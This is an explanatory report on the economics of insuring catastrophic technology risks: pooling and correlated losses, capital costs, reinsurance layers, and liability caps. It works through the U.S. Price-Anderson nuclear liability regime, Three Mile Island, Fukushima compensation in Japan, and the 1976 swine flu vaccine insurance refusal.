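# Insurability limits and state backstops for catastrophic technology losses

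## How insurance works and where it stops

A risk is insurable if private insurers can cover it at a price buyers will pay and have enough capital to pay the claims. Most technological accidents are insurable. When a boiler bursts, the insurer pays, and premiums rise a little the following year. Since the 1950s, though, insurers have refused, capped or excluded cover for reactor accidents, vaccine injuries, terrorism, pandemics, cyberattacks by states and, most recently, some harms from artificial intelligence. Some governments responded by limiting what the responsible company must pay. Others promised to cover losses above a set level (a state backstop) or improvised a rescue afterwards, and in several cases governments did nothing. Economists have argued about where the limit of insurability lies at least since Baruch Berliner listed criteria for it in 1982, but the underlying reasoning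 is mostly arithmetic.

### Pooling

An insurer collects a fixed payment, the premium, from many people and pays the few who suffer a loss. In the simplest form, a mutual, the policyholders own the fund. If a mutual has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss, it can expect 100 losses a year, totaling $100 million, or $10,000 per policy.

Suppose first that the losses are independent, meaning that one policyholder's loss doesn't change another's chance of having one. The yearly number of losses then has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), which is just under 10 losses, or about $10 million. In roughly two years out of three, total losses will be between $90 million and $110 million. As the pool grows, the standard deviation shrinks relative to total losses. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago explains that an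 insurer with 100,000 drivers can predict its total losses within a tight range.

If a single cause instead triggers all 10,000 losses, again with a 1% chance per year, the expected loss is still $100 million. But the bill is zero in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other year. Insurers call this exposure to one event across all their policies accumulation risk. *Catastrophe Risk Insurance*, in the 2007 Economic Report of the President, compares the two kinds of risk. About 4.5% of American passenger cars had an accident in a given year, and that rate barely changed from year to year. Flood claims per 100,000 insured properties varied widely, even though the federal flood programme covered millions of properties.

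Real pools fall between the extremes, and even a slight correlation makes the yearly bill much less predictable. If every pair of the 10,000 policies has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the yearly bill rises from $10 million to $100 million, as large as the expected bill. Enlarging the pool then barely helps. Going from 10,000 to a million policies would cut the standard deviation from 10% of the expected bill to 1% if the policies were independent, but only from 100% to 99.5% with the 0.01 correlation.

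Insurers hold capital, their own money, to cover losses in bad years. The Berkeley economist Dwight Jaffee notes in his *Commentary* (2006) on work by David Cummins that the capital needed per policy approaches zero as the pool grows, but only if the risks are independent. Jaffee adds a worse case, in which losses have "fat tails", meaning that the chance of ever larger losses falls so slowly that one event can outweigh everything else in the portfolio. If the tails are fat enough, an insurer that splits its money equally between two such risks may face more danger than if it had taken only one, and it may sensibly prefer to take none.

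### Capital and the price of cover

Insurers use premiums to cover losses in an average year and capital to cover losses in a bad one. Regulators decide how bad a year that capital must cover. European law requires enough to cover losses over one year at a 99.5% confidence level. *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, from the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, reproduces the relevant article. *Solvency Risks*, from the Austrian regulator, FMA, describes this standard as the largest annual loss to expect on average once in 200 years.

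The one-in-200-year loss for the pool of independent risks is about $126 million, so the insurer needs only about $24 million beyond its premiums. For the pool whose losses share a common cause, the one-in-200-year loss is the full $10 billion.

Capital isn't free, since the owners could invest it elsewhere, and in the United States the income it earns while it waits is subject to corporate tax. Say investors want 10 percentage points a year more than safe bonds pay. Write E for the expected bill, V for the one-in-200-year bill, r for that extra return and P for total premiums. Ignoring office costs, premiums must cover the expected bill plus the cost of whatever capital fills the gap:

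P = E + r(V − P), which gives P = (E + rV) / (1 + r).

The independent pool can charge about $10,240 per policy, slightly more than the expected loss of $10,000, but the pool with the common cause must charge $100,000. Policyholders in both pools face the same 1% chance of losing $1 million, and few would pay $100,000 a year to insure against it.

A capital rule of this form can also miss losses rarer than its one-in-200-year threshold. If the common cause had a yearly chance of 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 100, the one-in-200-year loss would be zero, and the rule alone would require no capital against a $10 billion loss.

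The tenfold price is not just an artefact of the assumptions. Kenneth Froot of Harvard Business School, Froot (1999), in *Introduction to "The Financing of Catastrophe Risk"*, describes a contract in which Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway covered $1.05 billion of losses for the California Earthquake Authority at $113 million a year. Modellers put the yearly chance of a payout at 1.7%, while the premium was 10.75% of the sum at risk, or 6.3 times the expected loss. Put those figures into the formula, treating each year separately, and r comes out at almost exactly 10%. (Berkshire did somewhat better than that, because it collected four years of premiums in the first two.)

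Froot finds such prices puzzling. Earthquakes and hurricanes are almost unrelated to the stock market, so investors who each held a tiny slice of the risk should accept little more than the expected loss. He considers a shortage of reinsurers' capital as one explanation, citing the jump in prices after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and their gradual fall afterward. Jaffee suspects that managers' incentives also play a part. An executive whose company goes bankrupt over a single catastrophe loses their job and reputation, even if shareholders could have absorbed the loss. Jaffee quotes the head of Allstate, an American home and car insurer, who said after Hurricane Katrina that insurance is for "things that happen with great frequency" and that rare, very costly events are the federal government's responsibility.

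Reinsurance capital is far more plentiful now than it was in the 1990s. In September 2026 the broker Aon put it at a record $800 billion worldwide (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*), compared with an estimate of about $400 billion at the end of 2005 in the Economic Report of the President. By mid-2026 the extra return on catastrophe bonds, a rival source of cover, had fallen back to its level before Hurricane Ian in 2022, according to Swiss Re's *ILS market insights* (2026). But the $800 billion has to cover every risk reinsurers have taken on, so it is not all available for any single catastrophe.

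### Limits, layers and reinsurance

An insurance policy has a limit, the most the insurer will pay, and usually a retention, the first part of the loss, which the policyholder pays (called the deductible or excess in car insurance). Insurers buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance, and divide large losses into layers. Each layer covers the part of a loss between two amounts and has its own payer.

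Froot gives the standard form. An insurer buys "$100 million in excess of $200 million", which means that it pays the first $200 million of hurricane claims itself and the reinsurer pays the next $100 million. The insurer can stack a second layer on top. From the top of the stack down, it looks like this:

| Band of loss | Who pays | If claims are $350 million | If claims are $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
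| Above $400 million | The insurer again | 0 | $200 million |
| $300–400 million | Reinsurer B | $50 million | $100 million |
| $200–300 million | Reinsurer A | $100 million | $100 million |
| First $200 million | The insurer (its retention) | $200 million | $200 million |

When reinsurance runs out, the insurer still owes policyholders the remaining claims and may fail. In Froot's data from the 1990s, insurers had reinsured less than 30% of their exposure to events that cost the industry about $5 billion, and an even smaller share for larger events.

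Florida's state-backed home insurer, Citizens, has a stack of this kind. For the 2026 hurricane season it counted $5.34 billion of its own surplus, $1.44 billion from a state hurricane fund and $2.82 billion of reinsurance and catastrophe bonds, $9.6 billion in all (Citizens, 2026). The reinsurance and bonds cost $276.5 million (Rosanes, 2026), a little under 10 cents per dollar of cover. One layer covers $160 million of losses above $1.05 billion, Reinsurance News reported. The state fund reimburses insurers for 90%, 75% or 45% of their losses above a retention, up to a maximum (FHCF, 2025), so insurers still bear part of every loss.

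Catastrophe bonds transfer risk from insurers to investors outside the industry. The investors put up money, which is held in safe securities, and earn a high return. If the defined disaster occurs, the insurer keeps the money. But the insurer gets nothing for a disaster outside the definition, so a bond that covers only hurricanes would not pay out for a tropical storm, even a ruinous one.

Reinsurance pools the risks of many insurers. Suppose 100 insurers in different parts of the world each hold the $10 billion common-cause risk, and the 100 causes are independent. Separately, they would need about $1 trillion in premiums and capital combined. A reinsurer that took on all 100 risks would expect one disaster in an average year and four in a one-in-200 year. It could operate with $40 billion, and the premium per policy would fall from $100,000 to about $12,700. So a loss that strikes every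 house in one region can still be insurable. Insurance runs into difficulty when a single cause hits all 100 insurers together, or when one disaster is large relative to the capital of the whole industry, because there is no wider pool to join.

### Moral hazard, adverse selection and the judgment-proof problem

The discussion so far has treated the chance of a loss as fixed, but insurance can change it. In an example from the Economic Report of the President, a homeowner with full storm cover has less reason to pay for storm shutters. Economists call this weakening of care moral hazard. Insurers try to reduce it with deductibles, inspections, premiums that reward precautions and refusals to pay when the policyholder has broken the terms. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, lists these tools in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) and points out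 that the hazard grows with the policy limit. This is a problem for catastrophe cover, which needs high limits.

Adverse selection occurs when the people who buy insurance are mostly those with the highest risk. Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of coastal homes, which lose an average of $3,000 a year to storms, and inland homes, which lose $1,000. If it charges everyone $2,000, inland owners drop out, coastal owners stay, and the insurer loses an average of $1,000 a year on each remaining policy. The insurer can avoid this by charging each group its own price, but only if it can tell them apart.

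Froot observes that natural disasters are relatively free of both problems because nobody causes an earthquake. He contrasts them with liability risks, where the policyholder's conduct matters and the policyholder knows more about it than the insurer does. Technological catastrophes mostly resemble liability risks.

The judgment-proof problem arises even without insurance. A party is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it could do. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes the consequences using an injurer who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. If that person is a driver with worn brakes, a $500 repair might cut the yearly chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. The repair is worth doing because it saves $1,000 of expected harm. But the driver can never lose more than $30,000, so under strict liability (the injurer pays whether careful or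 not) the repair saves the driver only $300. That is less than the repair costs, so the driver doesn't fix the brakes.

Under a negligence rule, a careful driver owes nothing. The same repair therefore removes the driver's entire expected penalty of $600 (2% of $30,000), so the driver pays for the repair. Shavell shows that the negligence rule reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because someone with few enough assets will still take too little care.

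People who could cause more harm than they can pay for are also reluctant to buy insurance. Full cover for the driver with repaired brakes would cost about $1,000 a year, and $700 of that would pay for damage the driver would otherwise leave to the victims. In Shavell's model, a risk-averse injurer buys no cover if their assets are below a certain level, and a risk-neutral injurer buys none if their assets are less than the possible harm. Compulsory motor insurance addresses this reluctance. Shavell's other example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. If the utility had to insure fully, it would in principle build the plant only if the benefits justified the risks.

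### Caps, exclusions, backstops and bailouts

Four arrangements determine who pays when a loss exceeds what the responsible party can pay, and people often confuse them. For example, a plant accident might do $1 billion of harm to the neighbours, when the owner has $400 million of assets and a liability policy with a $200 million limit.

| Arrangement | Insurer pays | Owner pays | State pays | Victims bear |
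|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | $200 million | $400 million | 0 | $400 million |
| Liability cap of $300 million | $200 million | $100 million | 0 | $700 million |
| Exclusion of this type of accident | 0 | $400 million | 0 | $600 million |
| State backstop above $600 million | $200 million | $400 million | $400 million | 0 |
| Bailout | $200 million | $400 million | Whatever the legislature votes | The rest |

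A liability cap is a law that limits what victims can claim. In the example, the cap leaves the owner with $300 million and the neighbours with most of the damage. A cap also weakens the incentive to take care, as poverty does, because the injurer won't have to pay for all the harm. Dari-Mattiacci (2004) counts an injurer as judgment-proof if assets fall short of the harm "or if his liability is limited by statute", so even a very rich company is judgment-proof for harm above its cap.

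An exclusion is a term in a contract between the insurer and the owner, so the neighbours can still claim the full $1 billion from the owner. They lose only because this owner can't pay it. An owner with $5 billion would bear the whole loss. Where a policy neither includes nor excludes a cause, the insurer may find that it has given cover it never priced, known as silent cover.

With a backstop, the government agrees in advance to cover some losses, so it can set conditions such as a premium or a minimum retention. It can later recover its payments through surcharges on policyholders, which is called recoupment. Taxpayers bear whatever it doesn't recover, and losses above the backstop's ceiling fall on the victims.

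A bailout comes after the loss, and nobody can count on it. Congress used to handle disasters this way, starting in 1803, when it gave victims of a fire in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, more time to repay their debts to the government. A bailout may also go to the company that caused the loss instead of the people who suffered it. Expecting a rescue is a reason to take risks or skip insurance, an effect Trout calls charity hazard. A free backstop has the same effect, but a government that promises support in advance can charge for it.

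A backstop can turn into a bailout when its money runs out. The National Flood Insurance Program has sold federal flood insurance since 1968, with premiums and rules set in advance. After Hurricane Katrina, its losses were expected to total about $20 billion, and Jaffee wrote in 2006 that the US Treasury would have to cover nearly all of them with a one-time transfer.

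## 1957 to 2026: Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in September 1957 and has renewed ever since, determines who compensates the public after a reactor accident in the United States. It caps the nuclear industry's liability and requires the industry to arrange in advance to pay up to that cap. The international nuclear liability treaties of the 1960s grew out of the Act, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald et al., 2021), a report to Congress that consultants prepared for the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

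### Why insurers stopped at $60 million

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, which then sought liability insurance. Insurers formed pools in which each member took a share of the risk at every plant, and together they offered about $60 million in coverage.

In 1957, the year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, a team at Brookhaven National Laboratory studied the possible effects of a reactor accident for the Atomic Energy Commission. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740, assumed a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts, small by later standards. The worst accident the team thought possible could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do about $7 billion of property damage, as *Time* later reported. The insurers' $60 million would have covered less than 1% of the property damage.

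The Brookhaven team thought such an accident extremely unlikely, but the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* points out that they had no proper calculation of its probability. An insurer can't set a price without one. A 1965 update raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage.

Arceneaux and colleagues list four things that deterred insurers: the possible size of a loss, the lack of any basis for predicting it, the small number of reactors, and the small premium income. The last two are another instance of the pooling problem. If ten plants each pay $300,000 a year, the pool collects $3 million a year, and one full claim of $60 million uses up 20 years of premiums.

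Insurers also protected themselves by excluding nuclear accidents from their other policies. Every American property and liability policy has such an exclusion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025). An insurer in the pool therefore knows the most it can lose to one reactor, because claims on its home and car policies will not add to the loss. The exclusion also means that a family living near a plant cannot insure its own house against an accident there.

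The $60 million was the amount insurers were willing to lose on one plant, not their estimate of the harm an accident could cause. Adjusted for inflation at the rate Arceneaux and colleagues use, $60 million in 1957 was worth about $535 million in 2019. The private limit today is $500 million, slightly less in real terms than before the United States had a commercial reactor fleet, despite the growth in reinsurance capital.

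### The bargain of 1957

Congress wanted to ensure that victims could collect and that fear of enormous claims did not keep companies out of the industry. It required reactor owners to buy all the private insurance available, and the government agreed to pay up to $500 million per accident above that. Congress capped total liability at the sum of the two, $560 million, which was 8% of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case.

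The government charged almost nothing for its layer of cover. The fee, still in the statute, is $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity. For the reactor in WASH-740, that comes to $15,000 a year for $500 million of cover. At that price, the government breaks even only if it expects to pay the full amount no more than about once in 33,000 years.

Reactor manufacturers and utilities told Congress in 1957, and again at later renewals, that they would not go ahead without the liability cap, and Arceneaux and colleagues accept this. The witnesses had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, the claim is believable at least for suppliers, because a supplier such as General Electric stood to earn a modest sum on each plant while putting the whole company at risk.

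### How the industry replaced the government

The federal layer began to shrink in 1965, when Congress provided that each extra dollar of private cover would reduce the government's share by a dollar. Congress made a larger change in 1975, when it required every owner of a large reactor to promise to contribute up to $5 million per reactor if an accident anywhere in the country cost more than the private policy would pay. This contribution is a retrospective premium, which owners pay only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls the arrangement a self-insurance system for the industry.

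In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor. At $5 million per reactor, contributions came to $400 million. Together with private cover, which had reached $160 million, that equalled the $560 million cap. The federal layer for large reactors therefore fell to zero and has stayed there.

In 1988, two years after Chernobyl, Congress raised the retrospective premium to $63 million per reactor, payable at no more than $10 million a year. This raised the cap into the billions, because the law now defines the cap as the sum of the two layers. Congress also added a 5% surcharge for accidents that exhaust both layers. In 2005 it raised the premium to $95.8 million, with at most $15 million due in a year, and tied both amounts to inflation.

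The Price-Anderson Act was most recently extended, to 31 December 2065, by a March 2024 spending act, as the notes to section 2210 in the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare* show. The extension is often credited to the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear licensing reform that became law that July. According to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*, the confusion arose because both chambers had put the extension in their nuclear reform bills before moving it to the spending bill, choosing the House's 40 years over the Senate's 20.

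### A $30 billion accident

The amounts now in force are exact. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, a site with a large reactor must carry $500 million of private cover, and each reactor owes at most $158,026,000 per accident, plus any surcharge. The NRC counts 95 reactors in the scheme: 94 that operate and one closed unit at San Onofre in California that still takes part. An accident that does $30 billion of harm to the public would use the money like this:

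| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private policy for the site | | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158.026 million | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| No committed payer | | $13.74 billion |

Victims would collect about 54 cents per dollar of harm. An international fund to which the United States belongs might add as much as $57 million, which would barely change that share.

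The money would also arrive slowly. Each reactor owes at most $24,714,000 per calendar year, so the industry would pay at most $2.35 billion a year and would need until the seventh year to pay in full. Including the private policy, victims could draw on less than $3 billion in the first year. The NRC can ask Congress to advance the rest or, with congressional approval, borrow it from the Treasury, then repay it with interest as the premiums come in. Once total claims look likely to exceed the cap, a federal court must approve any payments beyond 15% of the cap. The court then divides the fund among the injured, property owners and people who may fall ill years later.

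Reactor owners must prove each year that they can make these payments, with evidence such as a letter of credit or a certified statement of cash flow. If an owner defaults, the NRC pays that owner's share and takes a lien on the owner's property. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that owners could afford annual payments of $20–50 million per reactor, and that above this level smaller companies and owners of several reactors might struggle. The present figure of $24.7 million is near the bottom of that range, but an owner of 20 reactors would still owe almost $500 million a year for an accident at another company's plant.

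The fund shrinks by about $166 million each time a reactor leaves the scheme. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes the private policy's $500 million as a single limit for the lifetime of the policy, so earlier claims at a site would also reduce the cover available for later ones.

A $30 billion accident is within the range of the industry's own estimates. Plant owners must estimate the off-site costs of severe accidents when they apply to renew a licence, and the most extreme cases Arceneaux and colleagues collected ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion.

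### Does the government pay the rest?

The Price-Anderson Act doesn't oblige taxpayers to cover losses above the industry's liability, though popular accounts often describe taxpayer funding as a third layer of coverage. Environment America's *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy* (2024), for instance, says that the industry would be liable for the first $16.1 billion and that taxpayers would be "on the hook to cover the remainder".

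Subsection (e)(2) of section 2210 provides that after an accident costing more than the cap, Congress "will thoroughly review the particular incident" and take whatever action it finds necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation to the public". Within 90 days of a court's finding that claims may exceed the cap, the President must send Congress an estimate of the excess, possible sources of money and at least one compensation plan. The Senate must then follow a fast procedure with limited debate. But the subsection appropriates no money and can't force a later Congress to spend any, and a plan has no effect unless Congress votes for it. In a footnote, Arceneaux and colleagues describe the provision as neither an indemnity nor a government guarantee.

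So the provision falls short of a state backstop. It commits Congress to a procedure, which could end in anything from full payment to nothing. Taxpayers might not fund the payment either, because subsection (e)(3) leaves Congress free to raise the money with a new charge on reactor owners. If Congress did nothing, victims would bear the $13.74 billion themselves, because their own insurance policies exclude the loss.

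The Act obliges the government to cover small reactors and university reactors for up to $500 million and to indemnify the Department of Energy's contractors for $10 billion, adjusted for inflation. Large commercial reactors lost this kind of federal cover in 1982.

### One payer and fewer defences

Price-Anderson directs claims towards the plant's operator, an arrangement called channelling. The operator's cover extends to anyone who may be legally liable, so victims don't have to work out whether a faulty valve, a bad design or a careless crew caused the release. At Three Mile Island, the same cover protected the owners, engineers and equipment vendors. American law lets victims sue parties other than the operator, unlike the law in Japan and many treaty countries, but the same fund pays the damages whoever is found liable.

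Channelling also helps insurers. Without it, the pool might have to write separate policies for the utility, the reactor's designer and the pump manufacturer, and a single accident could exhaust all three. Channelling lets the pool put all its capacity (the capital it is willing to commit) into one policy per site. The drawback is that a designer whose mistake causes an accident pays the victims nothing, so it has less reason to check its work.

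Since 1966 the Act has also removed most defences in the worst cases. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", claimants need to show only that the released radioactive material harmed them and how much the harm cost. The defendant cannot argue that nobody was negligent or that the claimant was careless. It can still argue that the claimant failed to limit the damage or caused the accident on purpose.

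Even with the waiver, claimants must still prove causation, which is the hardest part of any claim that radiation caused a cancer. The waiver also applies only if the NRC makes the declaration, which the agency declined to do after Three Mile Island.

### Duke Power and the cap's constitutionality

In the 1970s, residents near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina challenged the $560 million liability cap, together with an environmental group and a labour union. A federal trial judge ruled for them in 1977. He held that the cap bore no reasonable relation to the possible harm, encouraged carelessness, and gave victims nothing adequate in exchange for their right to sue.

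The Supreme Court reversed the district judge in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). The plaintiffs first had to show that the Act's liability cap injured them, although no accident had happened. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the plants probably would not exist without the Act. He therefore treated their everyday effects, such as warmed lakes and small releases of radiation, as injuries caused by the Act. Three justices agreed with the outcome but thought the Court should not have reached the merits.

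On the merits, Burger treated the Act as ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold if Congress had a rational purpose. He reasoned that any figure for the cap would be somewhat arbitrary, but that experts had told Congress an accident costing more than $560 million was very improbable, and Congress had promised to act if one occurred. He also doubted that the cap would make operators careless, because the licensing rules still applied and a utility that had an accident would probably suffer the largest loss itself.

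The Court left open whether the Constitution requires a substitute when a law takes away the right to sue. If it does, Burger held, the Act provides one. He reasoned that a guaranteed fund of $560 million and the waiver of defences were a fair exchange for an uncertain claim against a company that might soon run out of money. This argument applies the judgment-proof problem to a constitutional question, and it is the best one for the Act. In the $30 billion accident, victims would receive more under Price-Anderson than under unlimited liability if the operator and its insurer had less than $16.3 billion between them, and less if they had more.

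The argument from Congress's promise is weaker. The Court relied on it in upholding the cap, yet no victim could enforce it.

### What happened after Three Mile Island

Nine months after the decision, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, insurance adjusters were ready to hand out cash for living expenses. They asked evacuees to return any unspent money and received several thousand dollars back. The pools also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. Litigation continued until 2003.

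The total came to about $71 million, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses. This used roughly half of the private layer, which the NRC puts at $140 million at the time and Arceneaux and colleagues at $160 million, so no other reactor owner had to contribute. The record is good evidence that the private pool can pay quickly. But the accident had no detectable effects on health, so the larger industry layer has never had to pay, and nobody knows how smoothly collecting 95 assessments would go.

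Legal costs are a concern for a larger accident. At Three Mile Island, expenses made up 41% of what the insurers paid out. Congress responded in 1988 by letting a court refuse to pay legal costs from the fund when claims may exceed the cap.

The owner's loss was far larger than the public's. Cleaning up the plant took about 12 years and cost some $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. Price-Anderson covers none of that cost. The NRC now requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, so that a bankrupt utility does not leave a contaminated reactor behind.

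### What the cap is worth to the industry

A liability cap is a subsidy if it relieves reactor owners of a cost they would otherwise bear. No money changes hands, so economists have to value the subsidy by estimating the average yearly harm above the cap, which means estimating the chance of accidents that have never happened in the United States.

In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell inferred the chance of large losses from private insurance premiums and official worst-case estimates, then estimated the cost of losses above the liability cap. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about a tenth of that figure. The Congressional Budget Office published an even lower estimate in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), after Congress had raised the cap again. The last column below assumes a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs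 90% of the time.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | Per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, before the 1988 change | about $60 million | $7.60 |
| Dubin and Rothwell, after the 1988 change | about $22 million | $2.80 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, after the 1988 change | about $2.3 million | $0.29 |
| Congressional Budget Office | about $600,000 | $0.08 |

The figures are in dollars of different years, which accounts for only a little of the gap. Most of it comes from the tail of the curve. The average yearly loss above a cap C, up to a worst case M, is the sum of the chances of exceeding each amount between them:

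expected uncovered loss = ∫ P(loss > x) dx, from x = C to x = M.

Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of damage to a reactor core at 5% over ten years. If that covers the whole American fleet, it is about 1 in 18,000 per reactor per year. Suppose, then, that each reactor has a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 of an accident costing more than $500 million, and that the worst case is $200 billion. If the chance of exceeding a given loss halves each time the loss doubles, the uncovered loss above today's cap averages about $63,000 per reactor per year. If the chance halves only when the loss quadruples, the average is about $715,000. The fleet would have an accident above the cap about once in 6,800 years under the first assumption and about once in 1,200 under the second, so some six decades of commercial operation is too short a record to show which is closer to the truth.

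Premiums are also a poor guide to the likelihood of a catastrophic accident. A site with a single reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. If the premium covered only claims for the full limit, it would imply one such claim every 450 years at each plant, which insurers plainly don't believe. Most of the premium must go towards smaller claims, expenses and the cost of capital, and the share left for catastrophe is a guess.

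The low estimates seem more plausible than the highest, given what engineers now believe about how often accidents happen, but none of the estimates shows whether the cap is fair. A subsidy of $600,000 a year is trivial compared with a reactor's revenue, but the people who would bear the $13.74 billion in the worked example receive none of that subsidy and would face a serious loss.

### Japan had no cap

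Japan's 1961 Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage, by contrast, makes the operator alone liable, regardless of fault and without limit. In 2011, however, it required the operator of a large plant to hold only ¥120 billion of cover (about $1.5 billion at the time). Private insurers excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government sold operators a separate indemnity for those, up to the same amount.

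After the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the government paid the ¥120 billion due under its indemnity. By December 2023 it expected compensation to reach ¥9.2 trillion, so the indemnity covered a little over 1% of that amount. Decommissioning, decontamination and the storage of contaminated soil brought the expected total to ¥23.4 trillion. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated the damage at more than $200 billion in 2011 dollars.

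The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could not pay, and its unlimited liability would have bankrupted it. The law lets the government help an operator in that position if the parliament agrees, and in the summer of 2011 the parliament created a public body to do so. The government gives this body bonds, which it cashes to fund TEPCO's payments to victims. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators repay the state through yearly contributions over decades, while taxpayers bear the interest. In 2012 the state also put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and took majority control. Shareholders lost most of their money but kept their shares, and the banks that had lent to TEPCO avoided the losses a bankruptcy would have caused.

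Victims in Japan have therefore received far more than American law guarantees. At the exchange rate of late 2023, ¥9.2 trillion was roughly $65 billion, and the American layers would have covered about a quarter of it. Most of the money came through the state after an emergency vote, and the state could have voted for less, so the larger payout doesn't show that unlimited liability works better. The Japanese rule did keep the debt on the operators' books, so they and their customers are still repaying it.

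The United States and Japan pay for nuclear accidents in more similar ways than their laws suggest. In both countries, private insurance covers a small accident, other reactor owners contribute to the cost of a larger one, and compensation for the worst accidents depends on the legislature. The American industry agreed to its contributions in advance, whereas Japan improvised them.

### Did the insurers make reactors safer?

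Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that insurers helped make nuclear plants safer, and recommends a similar regime for AI developers. Nuclear insurers have almost no accident statistics to work from, so they send engineers to study the plants. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that writes all the liability policies, inspects the plants regularly and gives owners its reports and recommendations. It has no competitor that could copy its research or attract customers by scrutinizing plants less.

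The property insurer has more power. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' own mutual, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout relies here on the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* (1996) describes how INPO dealt with a utility that had ignored its warnings. INPO took the warnings to the company's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

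Retrospective premiums give operators a reason to support this kind of pressure, since each could owe $158 million per reactor for another operator's accident. They do much less to discourage carelessness, because the operator that has the accident pays the same retrospective premium as everyone else. An owner with one reactor therefore bears about 1% of the industry layer it has triggered. The premium for private insurance is also too small to matter much, at around $1.1 million a year for a plant that sells electricity worth hundreds of millions. Burger pointed out in 1978 that an operator's main potential loss is the plant itself.

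The timing also counts against giving insurers most of the credit. The pools had covered American reactors for more than 20 years before the meltdown at Three Mile Island, and INPO was created only after it. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, so nobody can separate the effect of the inspections from the effect of the regulation. In Rees's account, INPO's influence also depended partly on the NRC, because an executive who ignored INPO had reason to fear what the NRC would do next. Japan also had private nuclear insurers, but its utilities did not set up a body modelled on INPO until 2012, after Fukushima.

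Trout himself cites the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who are generally sceptical that insurers regulate well, but less so of mutuals. The nuclear record fits that exception. There is fairly good evidence that inspection works when it is done by peers who share the losses and backed by a regulator that can close the plant, but much less evidence that insurance prices changed how anyone ran a reactor.

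## 1976 to 1988: Vaccines and the American liability insurance crisis

In 1976 American liability insurers refused to cover the swine flu vaccine. Government doctors considered it safe, but the insurers feared a large number of lawsuits, whereas nuclear insurers in 1957 had feared a single accident that could cost billions. Congress moved the liability to the federal government. In 1985 insurers cut back coverage for much of American business at once. This time Congress took on none of the risk, and the largest companies founded their own insurers.

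### The swine flu refusal

In February 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one that killed about half a million Americans in 1918, infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. By April Congress had approved $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and the government had asked four manufacturers for 200 million doses.

On 25 June Leslie Cheek of the American Insurance Association told health officials that the manufacturers would have no liability cover for the vaccine after the end of the month. In the *Liability* chapter of their history of the episode, written for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg link the refusal to a lawsuit over a different vaccine. In *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), a federal appeals court upheld an award of $200,000 to a baby who caught polio after taking an oral vaccine. Wyeth had made the vaccine properly and packed a warning with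 it, and experts testified that the baby had probably caught a natural strain, but the court held that Wyeth should have made sure the warning reached the parents. According to the National Research Council's *Liability for the Production and Sale of Vaccines* (1985), a sceptical lawyer could conclude from such rulings that manufacturers would pay "one way or the other".

The insurers worried more about legal costs than about damages. Their policies obliged them to defend the manufacturers in court, and the cost of defeating a baseless claim did not normally count towards the policy limit, so their potential spending had no limit. They also expected a vaccination campaign led by President Ford in an election year to attract claims from people who had fallen ill for unrelated reasons. *The Swine Flu Program* (Staats, 1977), a federal audit, reports one insurance official's estimate that defence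 alone could cost $9.5 billion to $25 billion, or $48 to $125 per dose, even if no claim had any merit.

Between 1970 and 1975, manufacturers distributed more than 70 million doses of flu vaccine and faced fewer than 20 claims. The largest settlement was $26,000, and the manufacturers paid all the costs themselves because they fell within their deductibles. But nobody had ever urged the entire population to be vaccinated in a single autumn, so insurers believed they had no experience on which to base a price.

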